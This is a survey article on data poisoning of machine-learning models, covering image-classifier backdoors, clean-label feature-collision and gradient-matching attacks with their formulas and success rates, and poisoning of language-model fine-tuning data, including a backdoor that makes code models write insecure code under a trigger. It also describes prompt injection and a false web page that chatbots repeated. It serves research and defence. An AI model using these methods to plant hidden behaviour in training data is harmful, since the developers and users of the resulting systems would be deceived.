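# Data Poisoning: How Training Data Can Implant Behaviour in AI Models, and What Limits It

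## What is data poisoning, and where can it enter a model's training?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data (NIST, 2025). The attacker does not need access to the model, its code or the computers that run it.

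This is possible because nobody writes down the rules by which a spam filter, an image classifier or a chatbot responds. A training algorithm starts from a function $F_\theta$, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers $\theta$ (the parameters), and searches for the values that bring the function's outputs closest to the examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

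Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the answer attached to it, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from that answer. Each example adds one term to the sum. The formula treats planted examples the same way as legitimate ones, so anyone who can write examples has some influence over the result. The amount of influence depends on what outputs the other examples train the model to give.

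In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure and handing the victim a finished model. The review uses "data poisoning" when victims use their own procedure to train a model on data the attacker has tampered with, and "model poisoning" when the attacker also controls the procedure.

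### Who can write to each stage

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, goes through several rounds of training, and different people supply the data for each. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. No developer can commission that much writing, so developers gather it from the public web, where anyone who publishes could contribute. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that text injected by third parties can reach pretraining data at practical scale, so a contributor doesn't need to own a website.

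Fine-tuning turns this predictor of text into something that answers questions and follows instructions, by training it on a smaller set of instructions paired with example answers. According to Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, those pairs come from human annotators or AI-assisted pipelines, and developers often obtain them from third parties whose integrity they cannot fully verify. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) names crowdsourcing and open-source communities as the usual suppliers. Dataset contributors and contractors can therefore add data at this stage. They are a far smaller group than the people who publish on the web, but their examples directly affect how the model answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*,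 note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of altering web text.

Preference training usually follows. People compare two answers to the same prompt, or mark a single answer as good or bad, and the developer uses these records, called preference data, to train the model towards answers that people favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to score answers as people would, then trains the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Paid raters, contributors to public preference datasets, and ordinary users of products that feed approval clicks back into training can all add data at this stage. A rater contributes little text, perhaps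 only a choice between two answers, but that choice determines which way training moves the model.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which any outsider can reach through the web, from later stages, where attacks assume access that arbitrary web participants lack. This distinction usually holds, but outsiders can also reach later stages through a public instruction dataset that accepts contributions from strangers, or a product that learns from its users.

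### Kinds of poisoning and how researchers measure them

A poisoned example is a training item that someone has added or altered to poison the model. It can be an image with its label, a web document, an instruction with its answer, or a recorded preference. In dirty-label poisoning, the labels or answers are visibly wrong, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, every example looks normal and has a label or answer that a reviewer would accept. NIST describes clean-label poisoning in terms of what the attacker controls, which is the item but not its label. Malware detection works this way because anyone can submit a program file to a threat-intelligence service, where antivirus tools then classify it. Correctly labelled items can still mislead a model because it learns from the fine detail of an input as well as from its label.

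Attackers also have different goals. Some want to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls an availability attack because users lose a working system. Flipping labels can do this, though it may require changing a large share of the data, and the damage usually shows in the accuracy figures that developers monitor. A targeted attack changes the model's response to a few chosen inputs without affecting its general performance. A backdoor is implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging from faint visual patterns to words, sentences and writing styles, and notes that backdoor attacks preserve accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

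NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, because someone has to present the trigger. This requirement may be easy to meet with language models. If the trigger is a topic or a name, ordinary users will supply it without knowing.

Two numbers describe the size of an attack. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. The same count is a lower rate in a larger training set, so the two numbers can give quite different impressions of an attack. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion, which trained on more text.

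The attack success rate is the share of test cases meant to trigger the implanted behaviour that do so. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote it for a classifier $f$ as $\Pr(f(x^b) = y^t)$, the probability that an input $x^b$ carrying the trigger receives the attacker's chosen label $y^t$. They gave a rate above 90 per cent as an example of a high one. Researchers also report accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that answered $y^t$ to everything would have a success rate of 100 per cent. Souly and colleagues also measured whether a similar-looking but different feature triggered the behaviour, which tests how precise the backdoor is.

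### Why a few examples can be enough

A simple model that reads handwritten digits from small greyscale images might score each digit with a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the bottom right pixel is dark, with the value zero, in every honest image, and let $w$ be the weight that links this pixel to the score for "5". In every honest image the pixel contributes $w \times 0 = 0$ to that score, whatever the value of $w$, so honest images place no constraint on $w$, however many the developer collects.

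An attacker now adds a few images of other digits, each with a bright corner and the label "5". Only these images affect $w$, and they all push it up. Training can keep raising $w$ until a bright corner outweighs the rest of the picture. This depends on the planted images having the same label, because with assorted labels their effects on $w$ would largely cancel. In an ordinary test image the corner is dark, so $w$ contributes nothing and the test score stays the same, apart from small side effects of the planted images on other weights.

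Real networks can behave in the same way, although they are not weighted sums. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after checking that the corner was always dark. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The poisoned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 per cent of the time. A validation set contains only clean images, so checking accuracy on it could not have exposed the backdoor.

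These results are better evidence that a backdoor can stay hidden than that it needs few poisoned images, since the smallest share of backdoored images that the paper highlights is 10 per cent. An always-empty corner is also an unusually favourable case for the attacker, because when a trigger feature also appears in clean data, the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones.

### From spam filters to image backdoors

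Spam filters were early targets because they learned from mail that spammers themselves had sent. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers got spam past already trained filters by changing a few words. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks at training time from attacks at test time, and NIST places the first known poisoning attack in the same year, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, using spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. After training on it, the filter treated those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, it misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The messages were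 correctly labelled as spam, so checking the labels would have found no errors. The figure of 1 per cent understates how much text the attacker added, as the paper acknowledges, because the messages were very long. At 2 per cent of the mail, they contained more than six times as many tokens as the entire original dataset. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, then calculated which added example would do the most damage. Their target was a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In the runs they illustrate, adding a single point to a training set of 100 digit images raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. This was a worst case, in which the attacker knew both the algorithm and the training data.

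Most of this work made a model worse in ways its owner would eventually notice. Two 2017 papers aimed to leave the model's ordinary performance intact. Besides the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs that misclassified more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they bore a small sticker. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office. Their attacker was a firm the user had hired to train the model, so it could alter the training procedure. Chen and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the data and could only add examples to the training set of a face-recognition system. Adding around 50 images to some 600,000 clean ones, fewer than one in ten thousand, gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent, and the trigger could be a physical object such as a pair of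 reading glasses. This extended the threat from dishonest suppliers of models to anyone who could add a few examples to the training data.

### Text that a model only reads

Poisoning in this sense changes a model's parameters, but much of what is called poisoning does not. When a chatbot answers a question, the software around it often fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Anyone who controls one of those pages can steer the answer. In prompt injection, the planted text contains instructions, and it works because a language model receives instructions and the text it reads through the same channel. NIST distinguishes the two abilities: "training data control" is the ability to insert or modify training examples, and "resource control" is the ability to modify what a system takes in at run time. Removing a planted page frees later answers generated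 without it from its influence, but removing a poisoned example from a dataset does nothing for a model that has already trained on it.

A false page can mislead a chatbot without containing any instructions. In February 2026 the journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, according to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating the claim. That speed suggests they found the page through search rather than learning the claim in training. A search engine can pick up a new page within a day, whereas developers do not pretrain a new model overnight. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* called it a modern search-optimisation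 trick, which fits the facts better than the heading of training data used in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Germain himself compared it to the old practice of fooling search engines in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

Researchers also do not always separate poisoning training data from planting text for a model to retrieve. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses planting items in a chatbot's retrieval database under the heading of poisoning and backdoor attacks, while noting that this kind of attack needs no training. A lie written for live search may also enter the training data if it is still online when a crawler next gathers text for pretraining. Taking the page down will then not undo what the model has learned from it.

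## How can correctly labelled images mislead a classifier?

The backdoored digits and traffic signs of 2017 had wrong labels, which a developer can find easily. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) added 100 mislabelled images with a trigger to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and ranked the whole set by how badly each image's label matched the classifier's prediction. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images, whose labels were visibly wrong.

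Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found several ways to poison a classifier with correctly labelled images. All of them rely on the difference between what a person sees in an image and what a network computes from it.

### Feature collision

The early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into a list of numbers called features, which reflect things like textures and parts of objects. The last layer draws boundaries between the classes in the space of these features. Two photographs of dogs usually lie close together in that space even if hardly any of their pixels match. But because features depend on pixels in a complicated way, a change too small for a person to notice can move an image far in that space.

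Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this. The attacker chooses a target $t$, which is a test image that the network should later get wrong, and a base image $b$ from the class that the attacker wants as the answer. The poisoned image $p$ is the solution of

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

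Here $x$ is a candidate image, $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for it just before the last layer, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ measures straight-line distance. The first term is small when the candidate's features are close to the target's, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, is small when its pixels are close to the base image's. The resulting image $p$ looks like the base image to a reviewer, who correctly gives it the base image's label.

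The simplest case is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example in feature space. Suppose the target is a photo of a dog, and its nearest training example is another dog at a distance of 0.5, so the classifier answers "dog". The attacker adds an image that looks like a fish and is labelled "fish", but is only 0.1 from the target in feature space. The classifier now answers "fish", even though every training label is correct. Most other dog photos are unaffected. A dog photo at a distance of 1 from the target is at least 0.9 from the planted fish, so it is still classified as a dog if it has a dog example closer than 0.9.

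A neural network classifies an image by which side of a boundary it falls on, rather than by its nearest neighbour. Training moves this boundary until the poisoned image is on the fish side, and the target tends to end up there too because it lies right beside the poisoned image.

The attack works best when the features stay fixed. Developers often take a network trained by someone else on a large collection, freeze its features and train only a new last layer for their own task. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on such a network, pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Using 900 pictures each of dogs and fish, they ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned image. All of them succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on the test set fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage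 points from 99.5 per cent. In 2017 Koh and Liang had used a different method on the same task and succeeded 57 per cent of the time.

This was an easy case for the attacker. Training adjusted 2,048 weights in the last layer to fit only 1,801 examples, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues note that a 100 per cent success rate is not possible in general. The attacker also had to know the network and its weights, though not the rest of the training data. An attacker could plausibly know these when many developers start from the same few public networks.

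When the developer trains every layer, $f$ itself changes. A single poisoned image failed in this setting because training adjusted the early layers until the image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images made from varied base images, each with a faint overlay of the target. Training could no longer easily separate all of them from the target, and often moved the target into their class. On CIFAR-10, about 60 per cent of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded. Attempts to have a plane classified as a frog succeeded 53 per cent of the time for randomly chosen planes and 70 per cent for planes that the network had classified with low confidence. These tests all started from pretrained weights, so they do not show what happens when a network is trained from scratch.

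In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to make the attack work without knowledge of the victim's network. Their method, convex polytope, surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space. A later refinement, bullseye polytope, puts the target near the centre of these images, which makes the attack more likely to work on another network.

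### Label-consistent backdoors

Feature collision changes the classifier's answer for one chosen photograph. A backdoor works on any image with the trigger, but it is harder to plant with correct labels. Tsipras and colleagues first tried simply adding the trigger to ordinary images of the target class. Even with the trigger on a quarter of that class's training images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

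Correctly labelled images can mislead a classifier because training corrects the network more strongly when it gives the labelled class a lower probability. With the usual loss for classifiers, $-\log q$, where $q$ is that probability, each example pushes up the score of the labelled class with a strength of $1 - q$. Suppose a picture of a bird has the label "bird" and a trigger in the corner. If the wings and beak already bring $q$ to 0.99, the push is 0.01, and the weights that connect the trigger to "bird" barely change. If something has weakened those cues so that $q$ is only 0.2, the push is 0.8, which is 80 times as strong, and the trigger is now the easiest feature for the network to use.

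Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify while keeping them recognisable to people. One version used an image generator to shift each picture part of the way towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small adversarial changes, which are calculated to make an existing classifier give a wrong answer. With the second version, 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 per cent of the training set, gave the attack a success rate above 50 per cent for half of the classes. The researchers trained these networks from scratch, and accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change. With a fainter trigger, 75 images were too few, but about 300 were enough.

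They also checked that the backdoor worked for the reason they had proposed. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was no higher than on clean ones. The loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout, so the network had learned to classify them by the trigger rather than their content.

Using correct labels weakens the attack somewhat. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the older attack with wrong labels, 75 images were enough to make it very effective. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but stealthier than dirty-label ones. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) report a similar general belief about text in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*.

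### Gradient matching

Feature collision needs features that training leaves more or less alone, and a network trained from scratch has none at the start. An attacker who wants such a network to misclassify one unaltered photograph faces a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(F_{\theta(\Delta)}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(F_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

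Here $\Delta_i$ is the small change made to training image $x_i$ (zero for every clean image), $x_t$ is the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. The second part is ordinary training. The problem is difficult because testing any set of changes exactly means training the network again. *MetaPoison* (2020) estimated the result by simulating a few steps of training, and was the first work to demonstrate clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) reported in *Witches' Brew* that this method takes as much computation as almost 9,000 passes of normal training.

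Their own method avoids the simulation. Training moves the weights in small steps against the gradient, which is the list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises with each weight. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the training loss and $g_{\text{adv}}$ the gradient of the loss for the target with its wrong label. After one step of size $\alpha$, the attacker's loss has changed by approximately

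$$-\alpha \; g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, a normal training step also brings the network closer to the error the attacker wants. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the attacker's loss is $g_{\text{adv}} = (2, 1)$, and the clean images contribute a training gradient of $(-1, 1)$. The dot product is $-1$, so a training step of size 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by 0.1. If poisoned images add $(2, 0)$ to the training gradient, it becomes $(1, 1)$, the dot product becomes 3, and a step of the same size lowers the attacker's loss by 0.3.

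In gradient matching, the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as $g_{\text{adv}}$. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays aligned with $g_{\text{adv}}$ and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step. The alignment may not last, because the attacker matches the gradients for one set of weights, taken from a fully trained network, while the victim's network passes through many others during training. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and found that it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative during training on clean data.

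Gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the images (500) poisoned. The attack was tested against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and the rate is an average over ten targets, with eight newly trained networks for each. In the same framework, the feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time, and MetaPoison's full method 42.5 per cent. Gradient matching succeeded 80 per cent of the time on ImageNet with 0.05 per cent of the images (somewhat more than 500) poisoned.

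Results were weaker when the attacker did not know the network. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. This test allowed larger changes to each image, but the wrong label was the model's top answer in only one of five runs. It was among the top five answers in all five runs.

Training that adds noise to limit the influence of any single example weakened the attack, but bringing the attack's success rate below 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Filters that looked for unusual internal features did little better than guessing, though *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a method that detects gradient matching.

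### How much depends on the test

These success rates come from experiments with different networks, training methods and limits on how far an image may change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original tests of several attacks, using 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, and then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the attacks. The last row comes from a separate benchmark that applied the same rules to every method.

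| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated original test | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| Standard optimiser, with random crops and flips | 51 | 12–19 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (same as original) | 80 |
| Each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (same as original) |
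| Target photo mirrored | 7 | 40 | not applicable |
| Benchmark, whole network trained from scratch | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

(For convex polytope with the standard optimiser, the main text gives 19 per cent and the appendix 12.)

Even the recreated tests differ from the originals. For planes classified as frogs, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a success rate of 80 per cent for feature collision, where Shafahi and colleagues had reported 53 per cent for random targets. The label-consistent backdoor fell to 1 per cent because random cropping and flipping can remove or move a trigger in one corner. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that this made such a trigger almost useless, but that a redesigned one still worked. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the one-corner version, so their figure is little evidence about the redesigned one.

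The mirrored photo matters most for claims about physical objects. An attacker might poison a system so that it fails to recognise a particular car, but the camera will never take exactly the picture the attacker used. If flipping the image defeats most attempts, changes in angle and light are likely to be a serious obstacle. Such changes matter less when the target is a fixed file, such as a picture someone uploads unchanged.

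The poison rate is a poor guide to the strength of an attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1 per cent while varying the size of the training set. The label-consistent backdoor succeeded 4 per cent of the time with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, and 92 per cent with 500 among 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent with 5 poisoned images among 500 to 26 per cent with 500 among 50,000. Comparing two attacks at the same poison rate can therefore be misleading unless the datasets are also the same size.

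They also questioned whether the images were clean. One feature-collision image that started as a cat was no longer recognisable, and a convex-polytope image of a plane was full of visible noise. But people can miss the changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images that had altered content and correct labels. Whether an attack counts as "clean-label" therefore depends on how much it changes each image, and a stricter limit on those changes usually makes the attack less successful.

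Some clean-label attacks did succeed in the benchmark. With frozen features from a network the attacker knew, bullseye polytope succeeded 85 per cent of the time using 25 poisoned images among 2,500, but only 8.5 per cent of the time on networks the attacker had not seen. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, gradient matching averaged a 26 per cent success rate across three network designs, while the five other methods stayed below 3 per cent. The criticism is strongest for the earlier attacks. An attacker who knows how the victim trains can also design for those conditions, but the one-at-a-time tests mostly did not allow this.

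### What later work has added

Han and colleagues reran several of these attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and no defence. Feature collision succeeded in 15 to 35 per cent of trials and bullseye polytope in 95 to 100 per cent, both against networks whose pretrained features the attacker knew. Gradient matching succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of trials against networks trained from scratch. The ranges cover different limits on how far each pixel could change. Under the strictest limit, gradient matching reached 75 per cent, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues had measured 45 per cent with the same network design, limit and number of images. Han and colleagues ran only 20 trials per setting, so their standard error is about 10 points, but the gap also suggests that details of training still affect the result.

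Clean-label backdoors have improved more clearly. Han and colleagues tested two newer methods on networks trained from scratch, again with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. The first, Narcissus, calculates a trigger that itself strongly suggests the target class. The attacker needs no access to the victim's training set, and the attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time. The second, Wicked Oddities, keeps an ordinary trigger but selects which images to poison, because some contribute much more to the attack than others. Its three variants had success rates between 90 and 94 per cent. These figures are far above the 1 per cent for the label-consistent backdoor in the benchmark, though each attack used its developers' own settings rather than the benchmark's common rules.

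Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues tried bullseye polytope on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With 250 poisoned images and a network trained from scratch, the attack succeeded in 30 per cent of trials.

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 test photographs of planes classified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. They repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks succeeded all eight times, and 17 per cent succeeded three times or fewer.

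They could partly predict which images would be vulnerable without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks from different starting weights and recorded how often each test image received its correct label over the course of training:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{100 \times 40}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{40} c_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if network $i$ classifies the image correctly after $j$ of its 40 passes through the data, and 0 otherwise. EPA, short for ergodic prediction accuracy, is therefore the share of correct predictions across all networks and stages of training. Attacks on the planes with the highest EPA succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those with the lowest. This fits the earlier finding by Shafahi and colleagues that planes classified with low confidence were easier targets. But Xu and colleagues found that confidence at the end of training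 did not reliably predict vulnerability, and EPA itself did not predict it consistently on Tiny ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets, because averaging over random images makes the attacks look stronger than they are. This makes sense if the attacker needs the classifier to mislabel one particular image. An attacker who would accept any of several images can choose the easiest, so the average understates the threat from that attacker.

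## What can a few harmless-looking examples do in fine-tuning data?

A reviewer can easily see that a picture of a dog labelled "fish" is wrong and remove it. In a chatbot's fine-tuning data, the label is a whole answer, and many answers to the same instruction can be acceptable. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes open-ended question answering as a task with no ground-truth labels. A reviewer can still check that each answer is accurate, relevant and polite, but in clean-label poisoning every answer passes, and the harm lies in a pattern across many of them.

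Suppose a fine-tuning set contains $a$ favourable answers and $b$ critical ones about some policy, all of them reasonable. If the model gives a favourable answer with probability $p$, its total loss on these examples is

$$-a\log p - b\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = a/(a+b)$. With ten answers of each kind, $p$ is 0.5. If someone adds 30 favourable answers, $p$ rises to 40/50, or 0.8, although a reviewer who read the new answers one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, give the example of a collection of news articles that mostly take one side of an issue.

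The formula does not include answers about other subjects, so collecting more of them would not dilute the effect. This is a simplification, because real models share parameters between subjects, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples predicts an attack's success better than their share of the data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Changing how a model treats a name

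Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, gave an early demonstration in large language models. They fine-tuned versions of Google's language model T5 on ten datasets for classifying text as positive or negative, or as toxic or not. They used about 500 examples from each dataset and added poisoned examples to five of the ten. In the clean-label version, the poisoned examples were positive texts that mentioned a chosen name and were correctly labelled "positive". The researchers then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other tasks and counted how many the model classified as positive.

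With 100 clean-label examples, about 2 per cent of the training data, the model misclassified 55.6 per cent of these texts. With 400, it misclassified 77.6 per cent. Dirty-label examples, which were negative texts labelled "positive", were more effective. With 100 of them, the model misclassified 92.8 per cent. Accuracy on texts without the name did not change. None of the 13 test tasks was in the training data, so the model had applied what it learned about the name to new tasks.

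Wan and colleagues also tried two defences. Training for two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8 to 21.4 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing the 6.3 per cent of examples with the highest loss eliminated half of the poisoned ones. Both tests used dirty-label examples, so they are weak evidence about poisoned examples with correct labels.

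### Ten examples in a thousand

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that write whole answers, rather than choosing between labels as those models did. The attacker wants a model to mention something, such as a particular country, whenever it does one kind of writing task, and to behave normally otherwise. The attack needs no separate trigger because a request for that kind of writing is enough.

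Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The training data combined 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks with 10 poisoned examples, whose natural-sounding answers included an item chosen by the attacker. The item was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name, and it could be one fixed expression or any member of a category. Each poisoned answer mentioned it either once or five times. These options gave 16 versions of the attack for each model.

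In the main test, the models wrote a text of about 500 words from a poem's title. The item appeared in 38.8 per cent of the outputs, averaged over all models and versions. With the version that worked best on each model, 11 models had success rates above 70 per cent, the highest being 91.5 per cent. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1 per cent. To achieve these rates, an attacker would have to find the best of 16 versions for a given model. An attacker with one attempt and no way to test it would probably get closer to the average. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were lower, at 22.0 and 12.3 per cent.

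To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts from 50 ordinary tasks that were not in the training data. The item appeared in 0.47 per cent of the answers on average, and in up to 6.6 per cent for a single model and version. It never appeared in answers to the same prompts before fine-tuning, so the poisoning caused it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of one percentage point, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the attack.

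Sun and colleagues compared 864 combinations and found that the task, the length of the answer and the number of mentions best predicted the success of poisoning. The partial correlations, which measure the link between one factor and success while holding the others constant, were 0.46 for the task, −0.40 for length and 0.37 for mentions. Model size had no significant effect (0.05). When each poisoned answer contained a fixed item once, success averaged 33.7 per cent for 100-word answers and 11.4 per cent for 1,000-word answers.

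They also trained a classifier to predict from such factors whether an attack's success would be high, medium or low. It was right 71 per cent of the time for models left out of its training data, but only 48 and 38 per cent for the two other tasks. Adding the average length of each task's input raised the figures for those two tasks to 75 and 83 per cent. But with three tasks, average input length has only three values, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on a fourth.

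Some models learned a general rule from the poisoned examples instead of just memorising the items in them. When the item could be any year in a certain range, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39 different years. Searching a model's outputs for the exact words in the poisoned examples could therefore miss much of the effect. When the items were people's names, though, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen most often.

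The training method also made a large difference. Most of these results come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Sun and colleagues measured average success of 43.1 per cent with LoRA and 4.7 per cent when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poisoned examples. However, they also used a learning rate ten times smaller for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, cutting it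 tenfold reduced success from 92.8 to 29.9 per cent, so it may explain some of the difference.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen and colleagues looked for a trend across 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the poison rate was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 per cent. They tested three situations, only one of which involves an outsider who plants data:

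- The person who fine-tunes the model wants it to answer harmful requests, and adds examples of it doing so.
- A company collects news commentary carelessly and ends up with text that is hostile to one politician. Nobody intends any harm.
- An outsider plants programming examples in which the code has a security flaw only under a certain condition, which creates a backdoor.

The one-sided commentary is the closest of these to clean-label poisoning. In each case, another language model scored the fine-tuned model's behaviour from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then estimated

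$$\text{change in score} = c_{\text{series}} + c_{\text{rate}} + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the two constants allow for differences between model series and between poison rates. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learn more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for one-sided commentary and 0.024 for flawed code. The first figure means that a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher. The first two results are statistically significant, but the third is not (p = 0.13).

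Google's Gemma-2 series probably goes the other way, with larger versions learning less. All three trends are significant when Gemma-2 is excluded, but the exception suggests that they may not hold for every series. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their poison rates may be much higher than an attacker could achieve by publishing text on the web. They also used only one form of LoRA, on models compressed to save memory.

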